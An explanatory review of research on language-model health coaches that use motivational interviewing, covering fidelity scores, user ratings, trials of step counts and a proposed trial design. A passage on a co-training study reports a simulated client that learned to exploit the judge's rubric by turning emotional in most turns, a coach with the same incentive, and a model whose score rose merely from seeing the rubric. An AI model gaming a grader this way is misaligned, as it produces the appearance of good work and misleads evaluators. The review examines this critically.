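Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives to it. The coach's reference model is its own version from the previous round. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The client's training uses the same loss with the preferences reversed.

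The team then tested the round-12 version of the coach on four simulated clients, again with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge:

| Coach | Average score (1–5) | Sentences that go against MI |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained coach | 4.24 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.5 with the scoring rubric in its prompt | 3.99 | 12.54% |
| GPT-5.5 with the co-trained coach's prompt | 3.73 | 11.62% |
| Qwen before co-training | 2.77 | 25.45% |

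Nearly all of the co-trained coach's lead over GPT-5.5 with the rubric comes from one client, which the co-training produced in round 8. On that client, the coach scored 4.25 and GPT-5.5 scored 3.33. On the other three, which were new to the coach, its average lead was only about 0.03. The drop in sentences that go against MI is more impressive because it held across all four clients.

Training the client seemed to help, because a coach trained against an unchanging client levelled off at about 3.1. But the team measured this on the same round-8 client, which gave the co-trained coach an advantage.

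### What the score means after training

GPT-5.4-mini supplied the training scores, graded the test and played three of the four test clients. If it overlooks some kind of coaching mistake, the tested coach could have learned to make that mistake over the 12 rounds, and the test would not reveal this.

The simulated client learned to exploit the rubric. The rubric limits a coach's score for cultivating change talk to 1 or 2 if the coach tries to draw out motives while the client is upset. Over eight rounds, the share of the client's turns that the judge classed as emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5%. The Utah team explains that becoming emotional was the easiest way to lower the coach's score. Real clients presumably get upset less often than that when discussing exercise and diet. The coach learned from the same scores and had just as much incentive to find shortcuts.

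Giving a model the rubric can also raise its score without improving everything the rubric is meant to measure. GPT-5.5's average rose from 3.73 to 3.99 when its prompt included the rubric, but the share of its sentences that went against MI did not fall. With a resistant client, it averaged 3.79 even though the judge labelled a quarter of its sentences as going against MI.

One trained MI practitioner did the only human check, comparing 80 pairs of replies without knowing which reply the judge preferred in each. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 pairs (77.5%), where guessing would give about 40. This is decent agreement, but the team had picked the pairs with the largest differences in score, and the practitioner used the same rubric as the judge. The result shows that a person can apply the rubric much as GPT-5.4-mini does, but it doesn't show that the rubric captures good MI.

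Agreement was 90% in round 3, 80% in round 6, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. The team suggests that later pairs were harder to separate because both replies were competent by then. The coach may also have begun to produce replies with qualities that the judge favors but a practitioner doesn't value. With 20 pairs per round, the decline could also be due to chance. Someone guessing would match the judge on at least 13 of 20 pairs, the round 9 result, about 13% of the time.

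MIBot's scores are less vulnerable to this problem because its developers revised the prompt by reading transcripts with clinicians and did not train the chatbot on AutoMISC's labels. A convincing test of the co-trained coach would need conversations with real, ambivalent people, scored by MITI coders who had no part in the training. The Utah team lists a full expert MITI evaluation as a next step and concedes that it might change the coach's lead on the hardest client.

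## Does fidelity predict behaviour change when humans do the counselling?

Researchers who compare expert codes with user ratings usually treat the experts as the standard. A trained coder can judge better than a user whether a conversation is good MI, but not whether good MI, as coders define it, makes people more likely to change. Researchers have tested this with human counsellors for more than twenty years and found fairly modest evidence that it does.

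### Two accounts of how MI works

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) proposes that MI has two active components. In the technical component, the counsellor's skills lead the client to voice more change talk and less sustain talk, which in turn leads to a change in behaviour. This causal chain gives researchers a way to test the MI assumption that people talk themselves into change.

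The relational component is the counsellor's empathy and the "spirit" of MI, meaning a collaborative attitude that respects the client's freedom to choose. On this account, the relationship itself helps people change. The two accounts differ on what to expect from a warm counsellor who never draws out change talk. That counsellor's clients should do poorly if change comes only through the technical chain, but about as well as anyone else's if it comes only from the relationship.

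To test these ideas, researchers code recorded sessions, follow the clients for some months and calculate how strongly each step is associated with the next, usually as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

### What the meta-analyses found

Reviewers first pooled these correlations in 2009, from 19 studies of alcohol and drug use. Change talk was associated with better outcomes (r = 0.29, from two studies), and confronting, directing or warning was associated with worse ones (r = 0.43, from three small studies). Only two of the 19 studies had tested a whole chain from treatment to outcome, and only one of those supported the theory.

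Two more meta-analyses followed. Magill, Gaume and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, pooled 12 studies with about 1,000 clients. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with about 3,000. For the second, the team asked the original researchers for their raw correlations and got them for 34 of the 36 studies, so unpublished null results should have distorted it less. In the table, a positive number in the last five rows means a better outcome:

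| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More MI-consistent utterances → more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| More MI-consistent utterances → more sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| More MI-inconsistent utterances → more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Higher MI-consistent share → higher share of change talk | not tested | 0.11 |
| More change talk → outcome | 0.06 (not significant) | about 0 |
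| More sustain talk → outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Balance towards change talk → outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Coder-rated empathy → outcome | not tested | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Coder-rated MI spirit → outcome | not tested | 0.04 (not significant) |

Skilled counselling went with more sustain talk as well as more change talk, so the 0.55 in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. Longer sessions contain more of both, and an open question about drinking invites reasons for and against changing. Using shares instead of counts reduces this problem, and the link between the counsellor's skill and the client's language then drops to 0.11.

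The two behaviour-based MITI measures did even worse. The share of complex reflections correlated at only 0.05 with the share of change talk, and the reflection-to-question ratio at 0.03, which was not significant. The models in Jha and colleagues' benchmark beat the psychiatrist by wide margins on these two measures.

If change talk were the only route from skill to behaviour, we could multiply the two links to get the correlation to expect between fidelity and outcome:

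0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

With a correlation that small, a client whose counsellor scored above average would have about a 50.6% chance of a better-than-average outcome. This calculation assumes that both measures are normally distributed, and it leaves out any other way skill might help. Magill and colleagues also call the effects small, and conclude that more must be happening in counselling sessions than the theory specifies.

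### Change talk and sustain talk

The amount of change talk did not predict outcomes in either meta-analysis, although MI trainers put most of their emphasis on drawing it out. More sustain talk predicted worse outcomes in both. Change talk predicted outcomes only when measured as a share of change talk and sustain talk combined, so a client who gives ten reasons to cut down and ten reasons not to is probably no closer to changing than one who gives two of each.

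Some statements may also matter more than others, according to *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019), a preliminary meta-analysis of types of change and sustain talk. Findings from individual studies conflict on which types matter. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. The adolescents seldom said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but those who said so were much less likely to be abstinent one and three months later. Their statements of commitment did not predict outcomes, whereas in an influential earlier study by Amrhein and colleagues, strong commitment late in the session predicted success a year after drug treatment.

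None of this shows that sustain talk does harm. Someone who arrives determined to keep drinking will argue for drinking and keep drinking, whoever the counsellor is, so the correlation of −0.19 may largely reflect how motivated people were at the start. If so, a coach that changes the subject whenever a client voices doubts about changing would reduce the sustain talk in its transcript without affecting the client's drinking. Magill and colleagues don't recommend avoiding sustain talk either, since exploring ambivalence is part of MI.

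Most of the evidence also concerns behaviours that health coaches don't usually target. About 85% of the samples in the 2018 meta-analysis concerned alcohol or other drugs. In its one nutrition study with a long follow-up, by Pirlott and colleagues, change talk predicted better eating at least seven months later (r = 0.33), while sustain talk was not significantly linked to it. Magill and colleagues wonder whether sustain talk matters more when people are giving something up and change talk matters more when they are taking up a healthy habit. That would be encouraging for diet and activity coaches, but the nutrition study had only 43 participants.

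### Empathy, as coders and clients rate it

The relational account had less support than the technical one, since neither empathy nor MI spirit predicted outcomes. However, the counsellors worked in clinical trials, with training and supervision, and averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy. With so few cold or inattentive counsellors, a study can't show how coldness affects clients. Magill and colleagues therefore want the relational account tested in ordinary clinics.

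The scores covered a narrow range, but even if empathy varied twice as widely among ordinary counsellors, the correlation would rise only from 0.04 to about 0.08, assuming a linear relation. The effect would be larger only if very bad counsellors did disproportionate harm. That is possible, and an empathy rating would then help identify bad coaches but not rank decent ones.

MI research offers little evidence on whether clients' own ratings predict outcomes better than coders' ratings do, because the two later meta-analyses used only coders' data. The 2009 review included one relevant study, in which McNally and colleagues followed 73 heavy-drinking students. Those who rated their counsellor higher on MI spirit had better outcomes (r = 0.34), a far stronger link than coders' ratings have shown. But students in the control group had read magazines instead, and the ratings separated the two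 groups almost perfectly (r = 0.86). The 0.34 correlation may therefore mainly reflect that students who got MI drank less than students who read magazines. In a study of 44 cannabis users, higher spirit ratings from counsellors were associated with worse outcomes.

It is unclear whether clients or coders better predict who will change. When the two disagree about a chatbot, the coder is the better judge of whether it practised MI, but we have no good reason to think the coder is also the better judge of whether it helped. Magill and colleagues suggest that future studies measure the alliance between client and counsellor, which clients can rate directly.

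### How well MI itself works

A fidelity score could still be valuable if MI had large effects, because we would then want to know whether a coach was delivering it. For alcohol and drugs, the most thorough evidence is in Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), which pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, reports standardised mean differences: the gap between the groups' averages, divided by the spread of individual results. Positive numbers favour MI, and those marked with an asterisk are statistically significant:

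| MI compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A difference of 0.12 means a randomly chosen person from the MI group would do better than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time. Cochrane has moderate to no confidence in these results, and rated 69 of the 93 trials at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

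The review also found that, compared with no intervention, MI reduced substance use a little but made no detectable difference to readiness to change (0.05, from five trials). The evidence is of very low certainty, but it suggests that people can change without first reporting that they feel readier. This matters for chatbots because several chatbot studies have relied on a rise in readiness or confidence as their main sign of success.

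Reviews conflict on whether MI works for smoking. *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a bibliography, quotes one meta-analysis of 30 trials that found moderate effects on alcohol, drugs, diet and exercise but no support for MI in smoking. A later meta-analysis of 48 trials in medical settings lists tobacco among the areas where MI showed promise.

The largest recent review covers physical activity. In *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pooled 97 trials with 27,811 adults. Programmes that included MI increased total activity by 0.45 on the same scale, which the team converts to 1,323 extra steps a day, and added about 95 minutes a week of moderate to vigorous activity. But many of these programmes gave people far more support than the comparison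 group got, and programmes with MI did no better than others of similar intensity. The effect also shrank over time, with no evidence of benefit after a year.

That result weakens the case for using fidelity as a measure of success. If a programme without MI works equally well with the same amount of contact, a coach could score badly on the MITI and still get people to walk more.

### Did the better MI work better?

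The most direct test would be to compare trials with high and low fidelity, but few trials make this possible. Jha and colleagues, citing the Cochrane review, say that most effectiveness studies did not measure fidelity. The Cochrane reviewers ask counsellors to report the quality of their MI, so that future reviews include only studies of genuine MI. Zhu and colleagues planned to rerun their analysis without the low-fidelity trials, but they could not sort the trials into groups because the fidelity results were described too poorly.

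This gap counts for MI as much as against it, because some of the trials that found no benefit may have tested something a coder would hardly have recognised as MI. If so, the average effect of good MI could be larger than the reviews suggest. Consistent with this, an older meta-analysis of ten activity trials in people with chronic conditions found a small effect overall (0.19) and a larger one in trials that had confirmed fidelity.

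Other reviews count against a link between fidelity and behaviour change. A 2023 review by Beck and colleagues, listed in Miller's bibliography, covered 58 studies of behaviour change counselling, a brief adaptation of MI, in ordinary health care. Studies that followed official recommendations on fidelity did not find significantly larger effects. These recommendations are about how researchers should plan and check fidelity, so following them doesn't guarantee skilled counselling. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 72 trials, also in the bibliography, MI worked better when counsellors were not following a manual.

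### What a fidelity score can be used for

A measure can serve as a surrogate outcome only if raising it improves the outcome that matters. Correlation between the two is not enough. The studies behind the fidelity meta-analyses only observed what counsellors and clients said, so they can't show that making a counsellor more faithful to MI would change what clients do later.

Fidelity scores are still useful for checking what a coach did. If a trial fails, they help show whether MI didn't work or the coaches didn't deliver it. They can also identify coaches that lecture or confront, and the evidence against those habits is somewhat stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio of reflections to questions. But a difference in MITI scores between two competent coaches is almost no help in predicting whose clients will be more active in six months.

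### Why the link may not carry over to a language model

Even the weak link found in human counsellors might not hold for software. A person who gives good complex reflections has usually been listening closely, and the reflections may predict better results because attentive counsellors also help in ways that coders don't record. A developer can get a language model to produce more reflections by changing a line in its prompt, which would raise the count without adding the attentiveness or the unrecorded help that came with reflections in people.

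The causal chain also depends on how the client responds. In Jha and colleagues' benchmark the client's lines were fixed, so the models could not have drawn out any change talk. Ali and colleagues coded what real smokers typed to MIBot, and they describe client language as direct evidence of whether a session succeeded. In human counselling the share of change talk predicts outcomes, but only weakly (0.16). Reasons for change typed to a chatbot in a paid study might commit people to less than reasons spoken to a counsellor, or they might mean more if people are franker with software and have less urge to please it.

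MIBot, Aimi and even the scripted system Aimi was compared with all scored at or near the maximum for MI-consistent utterances. Scores this close together can't predict which system's users will change their behaviour, even if fidelity matters a great deal.

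## What happened to behaviour after the coaching sessions?

Fidelity and user ratings are both doubtful guides to who will change, so it would be better to measure what people do after coaching. Few studies of language-model coaches have done this for long. One of the longest tests, of the sleep chatbot HealthGuru, lasted eight weeks, and no trial of an activity, diet or sleep coach with a follow-up of three months or more seems to have appeared by late 2026. Two studies tracked people's steps for a month or more while a language model coached them.

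### The same app with and without a language model

The Stanford group behind GPTCoach built its next coach, Beebo, into an iPhone app. *Bloom* reports a four-week randomised test of it from May and June 2025. Beebo ran on GPT-4o and, like GPTCoach, chose an MI strategy before writing each reply. It checked in with users every week, agreed an exercise plan with them, wrote their notifications and summarised the data from their watches. A flower grew on the phone's lock screen as users completed the plan.

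The control group had the plans, the flower, the charts and the notifications, but no language model. They typed answers to Beebo's opening questions into a form, but the app didn't use those answers. They then built their own plans from menus and received notifications written from templates. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything the model added to the app, not the effect of MI alone. The team also reports no fidelity coding of Beebo's conversations.

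All 54 participants had worn an Apple Watch for at least three months before joining, so the researchers had an objective baseline recorded before participants knew about the study.

| | With the model (26 people) | Without it (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in steps per day | +994 | +1,648 |
| Met the guideline of 150 active minutes a week | 31% → 74% | 41% → 71% |
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health (1–5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
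| Satisfaction with one's activity (1–5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Confidence about exercising regularly (1–5) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Motivation to live more healthily (1–5) | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| "The system was empathetic", at the end (1–5) | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Time in the app on day 28 | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |

Both groups became significantly more active. The paper gives the gain as 1,680 steps a day for participants in general, but this seems to be the control group's gain. The team's statistical model, leaving out the days of the week and the random terms, was:

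steps = baseline + 1,680 − 692 × L + b × week + 229 × L × week

Here L is 1 for people who had the language model and 0 for everyone else, and b is a weekly trend that the paper does not report. Both terms with L are zero for the control group, which leaves the 1,680. The 1,648 and 994 in the table come from analysing the groups separately.

The difference of −692 steps has a standard error of 432, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1,540 to +155. The language model might have reduced people's walking substantially or increased it slightly, and the estimate is too imprecise to show which.

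It is also unclear which part of the month the −692 describes. If the weeks count from 1 to 4, as the printed formula implies, −692 is the gap projected back to a "week 0", and the gap in any later week is −692 + 229 × week:

| Week | Steps per day with the model, compared with without |
|---|---|
| 1 | −463 |
| 2 | −234 |
| 3 | −5 |
| 4 | +224 |

On this reading, the people with Beebo started with fewer steps, caught up by week 3, and averaged only about 120 fewer steps a day over the month. If the team instead counted weeks from the middle of the study, −692 is the average gap for the whole month. The paper's text describes the result both ways.

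The +229 is weak evidence that activity faded more slowly with the language model. The team had predicted this in advance, which makes it more credible. The estimates for distance, calories and exercise minutes are in the same direction, but these measures mostly record the same walks, so their agreement adds little. The interval for the +229 runs from about −40 to +500, which includes zero. The slow start and later catch-up could also be due to chance. If the people with Beebo happened to have a bad first week, the fitted line would begin lower and rise more steeply. Extending the line to week 12 would put them about 2,000 steps a day ahead, but four weeks of data are too few to support that projection.

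The model may have mainly improved people's attitudes, as the team thinks, and this might help them later, but the team ran no significance tests on the surveys. A standard test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the belief that one's activity is healthy, before correcting for the dozens of other survey questions. Confidence, the measure MIBot's developers relied on, did not change in either group, although both walked more. Motivation to live more healthily rose only in the group without the model.

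People with Beebo rated the app far more empathetic at the end, but they did not walk measurably more. Empathy ratings can also be inflated. The control group, which had no chatbot, still gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that Beebo cared about their wellbeing.

In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited the plans, the flower and the notifications with keeping them active. Those with Beebo liked being able to move a missed workout or swap it for something easier, but some found Beebo too lenient. One complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, and another that it "was talking me out of doing the work". A coach can respect a client's freedom to choose without offering to shrink the plan, so the leniency may be a fault in Beebo more than in MI.

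In early tests, shorter replies made Beebo seem less empathetic and supportive. The developers therefore kept the long ones, although they knew that talking too much is associated with poorer counselling. Users later complained that Beebo was wordy and repetitive.

We also don't know how much of either group's gain came from the app, because no group went without it. Participants had volunteered, took part in long interviews and earned between $126 and $250. The study also ran in May and June, while the baseline reached back into winter. Gains of this size don't require a language model. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* pools 37 trials in older adults with health conditions and finds that activity trackers added 1,671 steps a day in the short term, with very low certainty.

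### Six weeks with more or less empathy

Li and colleagues (the Columbia and Sony team, not the diet trial team) built three WhatsApp activity coaches on GPT-4o to try to isolate the effect of a single component. Each coach began with a session that followed the four processes of MI, then checked in every 48 hours to ask how the person had been, whether they had done the planned activity and how it had felt.

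One version instructed GPT-4o not to show empathy, and a "standard" version let it respond as usual. In the "clinical" version, a smaller model searched the user's messages for openings, such as a remark that they could have done better. Software then picked a type of response, favouring those that health professionals had used most often for that kind of remark, and instructed GPT-4o to use it. Participants switched versions every week, in one of three orders, so that each person used every version twice.

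The study began with 33 people who were inactive but interested in changing. Sixteen dropped out before trying all three versions, three filled in the surveys too inconsistently, and one had a faulty setup, which left 13. Ten of the 13 were women, and all were between 19 and 32. They reported their own step counts.

| Average rating or count | Non-empathetic | Standard | Clinical empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
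| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in following it (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Empathy, as users rated it | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was significant. The abstract's "larger overall average increase in step counts" comes from the changes within each week, which were not significant either. Steps rose by about 99 during a week with the clinical version and 82 with the standard one, and fell by 96 with the non-empathetic one, with margins of around 800 to 1,300 steps either way.

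Steps rose significantly with time in the study, by about 69 for every day someone took part (p = 0.001), or roughly 2,900 over six weeks, whichever version they were using. Participants liked that the chatbot held them accountable, and one felt "pressured to do something" because it would ask again. Intention to follow the advice fell over time (p = 0.037).

The evidence for empathy comes from two further results. Relative to the non-empathetic version, the clinical version's scores improved by 0.011 points a day for both intention (p = 0.031) and confidence (p = 0.047), or almost half a point over six weeks. For intention, this may be closer to a slower decline than to the faster improvement Li and colleagues describe. The paper reports that intention fell by 0.09 points a day, which would be nearly four points on a five-point scale over six weeks, but the averages stayed above 4. If the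 true figure is 0.009, intention fell slightly with the non-empathetic version and stayed about level with the clinical one.

There are other reasons for doubt. The p-values are only just below 0.05, and the team tested several outcomes. Within single weeks, confidence rose by the same 0.17 points with both versions. People also switched coaches every week, so the result means that the clinical version compared better with the non-empathetic one later in the study than earlier, not that anyone became steadily more confident over six weeks of empathetic coaching.

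Li and colleagues also report that fewer people quit while using the clinical version. Judging by the percentages, 9 of the 18 people who did not finish had their last conversation with the non-empathetic coach, 6 with the standard one and 3 with the clinical one. If the version made no difference, a split this uneven would still happen about one time in five. The effect is worth testing again, since a coach that keeps people for longer has more chances to help.

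The comparison between users and an auto-rater is the most useful part of the study. Users barely noticed differences between the coaches, and some thought the non-empathetic one was the most empathetic. In exit interviews, several said they hadn't been looking for empathy in an exercise coach. The auto-rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded 237 of the conversations and scored the non-empathetic coach significantly lower on all three aspects of empathy it rated. Its scores for the standard and clinical versions did not differ significantly.

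So the instructions did change what the coach wrote, even if users couldn't say how. Li and colleagues argue that empathy affects people without their noticing, citing correlations between Gemini's scores and users' answers after each chat. These correlations are weak; the largest, between the coach's warmth and the usefulness of its advice, is 0.25, and they report none with step counts. Gemini also rated the standard version nearly as empathetic as the clinical one. If empathy were responsible, one would therefore expect the standard version to have done better than the non-empathetic one, but the team found no reliable sign that it did.

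### A year with an app that does not converse

Twelve-month follow-up is available only for a different kind of AI. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomised 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight. They referred about half to Sweetch, an automated app, and the rest to a standard remote programme with human coaches. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes this as probably the first phase III trial to show that such an app can match human-led programmes.

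Participants succeeded if they met two conditions. They had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5% all year. They also had to do one of three things by month 12: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-led group.

The trial tested whether the app was "non-inferior" to the human programme, which the researchers had defined as less than 15 percentage points worse. The app passed, with a lower confidence limit of −8.2 points, but it could still produce about a quarter fewer successes than the human programme. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have met the goals without either programme.

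Unlike Beebo, the app used no generative AI or language model, according to slides from a talk, *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (Mathioudakis, 2026). It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward, to adjust its push notifications to each person's behaviour. There was no conversation, so a MITI coder would have had nothing to grade. The trial is therefore evidence that an automated programme can roughly match its comparator for a year, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can.

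The comparison of AI-led and human-led diabetes prevention programmes is the clearest case of users preferring one programme without getting better results from it. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that the human-led programme scored significantly higher in every area of a 30-item acceptability questionnaire. The app's highest score was below the human-led programme's lowest. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the app. Yet about the same share of each group met the health goals.

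People liked the app less, but its convenience may have made up for that. In the app group, 93% of people started their programme, compared with 83% of those referred to a human coach, and they typically started about two weeks sooner. A less popular programme can therefore do as well overall if more people start it. The ratings may still reflect how much the programme helped those who did.

In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) examined how 151 of the app's users engaged with it. The median user opened it on 98 of about 330 days, and use declined through the year. Half of those surveyed agreed that the digital scale had helped them, but only 29% said the same of the notifications, the part the AI personalised. The odds of meeting the health goals were 2.6 times as high for the third of users who opened the app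 most as for the third who opened it least. Lalani and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because motivated people may both open the app and lose weight, and early success may bring people back to it.

### Why nobody could measure maintenance

None of these studies measured maintenance, which means keeping up a changed behaviour for months after the support has stopped. Beebo was still sending notifications on the last day of its study, and the WhatsApp coaches were still checking in. Even the diabetes trial took its final measurements at the end of a twelve-month programme.

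| Coach | Last measurement | People | Main obstacle to measuring lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCoach | Same day | 16 | One conversation |
| Aimi | Same day | 18 | Participants played a part |
| MIBot | One week | 106 | No control group |
| Beebo | Four weeks | 54 | Too few people, support still running |
| WhatsApp coaches | Six weeks | 13 of 33 | Dropout, a new version every week |
| Llama 3 diet chatbot | Seven weeks | 81 | Small groups, support still running |

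Reviews of the wider field find the same shortage. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* covers 11 studies. Only one of them, the Sweetch trial, is randomised, and the review's evidence on chatbots comes from two small feasibility studies. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes most chatbot evaluations as small, short, non-randomised or mainly technical.

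Study length matters because early gains tend to shrink. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial with 7,711 people, again without a language model. People with the learning algorithm increased their daily steps by 286 more than the control group in the first month and by 201 more in the second, a decline that a four-week study would have missed.

Dropout makes a coach look more effective than it is, because people who stop exercising often stop answering surveys too. If the 13 people in the empathy study really did add 2,900 steps a day and the other 20 who started added none, the average gain for all 33 would be about 1,140. Longer studies have the same problem. *Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification* reports a gain of 1,092 steps a day during a three-month programme and 834 in the follow-up period, so about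 three-quarters of the gain lasted. Research on language-model coaches needs figures like this, but 25 of the 50 participants in that study had dropped out by the end.

Aimi's participants were mostly active people role-playing inactive ones, so their behaviour afterwards couldn't be used as an outcome. Self-selection is a less obvious problem with Beebo, whose users had answered an advertisement, owned a smartwatch and passed a screening for people at least thinking about exercise. They may have been about to become more active anyway. Randomisation keeps this from biasing the comparison between groups, but it could still explain the gain within each group. We also can't tell from these users how a coach would do with people who hadn't volunteered.

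Then there is size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For an average such as daily steps, the number needed is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the standardised difference between the groups, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
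|---|---|
| d = 0.8 | 25 |
| d = 0.5 | 63 |
| d = 0.3 | 175 |
| d = 0.2 | 390 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 |

With 54 people, the Stanford study could reliably detect only a difference between groups of about 0.78 standard deviations. A coach is unlikely to add that much to an app that already has plans and reminders. In the reinforcement-learning trial, the lead of 201 steps was only about 0.1 standard deviations, since the standard deviation was about 2,100 steps. Researchers can use fewer people if they adjust for each person's baseline step count, about half as many if baseline and later steps correlate at 0.7.

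For quitting smoking, where the outcome is yes or no, the formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 685 people in each group if 15% of one group and 10% of the other are abstinent. Both formulas give the number who must stay to the end, so a study that expects to lose a fifth of its participants has to recruit a quarter more than that.

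### A trial that could test both surrogates

To test whether fidelity scores or user ratings can substitute for measuring behaviour change, researchers would have to vary fidelity and ratings separately and measure behaviour afterwards. This is possible because a coach's warmth counts towards the user's CARE rating but not towards the MITI fidelity score. Comparing one good coach with no coaching would show only whether coaching works.

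The researchers could build four versions of one activity coach on the same model:

| | Plain manner | Warm manner |
|---|---|---|
| Draws out the user's reasons and asks before advising | 195 people | 195 people |
| Volunteers advice | 195 people | 195 people |

Comparing the rows tests the effect of MI with 390 people in each, enough to detect an effect of 0.2. Comparing the columns tests warmth in the same way, using the same 780 people. A fifth group of about 260 would have the same app, plans and reminders but no conversation, which would show whether talking to the coach adds anything. The study would need around 1,040 people in total, or 1,300 if a fifth drop out. This sample would be too small to show whether warmth matters more in a faithful coach than in an unfaithful one.

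Participants should be ambivalent about exercise, and doctors could refer them so that the study isn't limited to people already looking for an exercise app. Watches or phones would record their steps for three months before the coaching. The coaching would run for three months and then stop completely, while the devices would keep recording until month 12. The main result would be the difference in steps between groups over the last three months. The analysis should include everyone who was randomised, even people who never opened the app.

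Researchers would also need to check early that the versions differ as intended. MITI coders would grade a random sample of conversations, using both global ratings and behaviour counts, without knowing which version produced each one. Users would fill in CARE and the CEMI after a month. This check matters because users in the empathy study hardly noticed the difference it was testing. A short pilot could reveal that problem before a year-long trial begins.

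If the rows differed clearly on the MITI but not in steps, developers would have little reason to treat a higher fidelity score as a sign of a more effective coach. If the warm coaches got better CARE scores but their users took no more steps, developers would have little reason to treat user ratings as such a sign either. A finding that people who liked their coach walked more would not be enough to validate the ratings, since people who are doing well may rate their coach more generously. One trial could not settle the matter for every behaviour. A smoking trial would need about 1,370 people across the four coaches, with a breath or saliva test at the end, and should count anyone lost to follow-up as still smoking.

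Keeping the same model throughout a trial would be difficult. The diabetes trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024, and the maker of its app updated the app during that time. A company that hosts a language model may change or withdraw it sooner than that, and participants who joined late would then get a different coach from those who joined early. Researchers could avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and running the same copy until the last participant finished.
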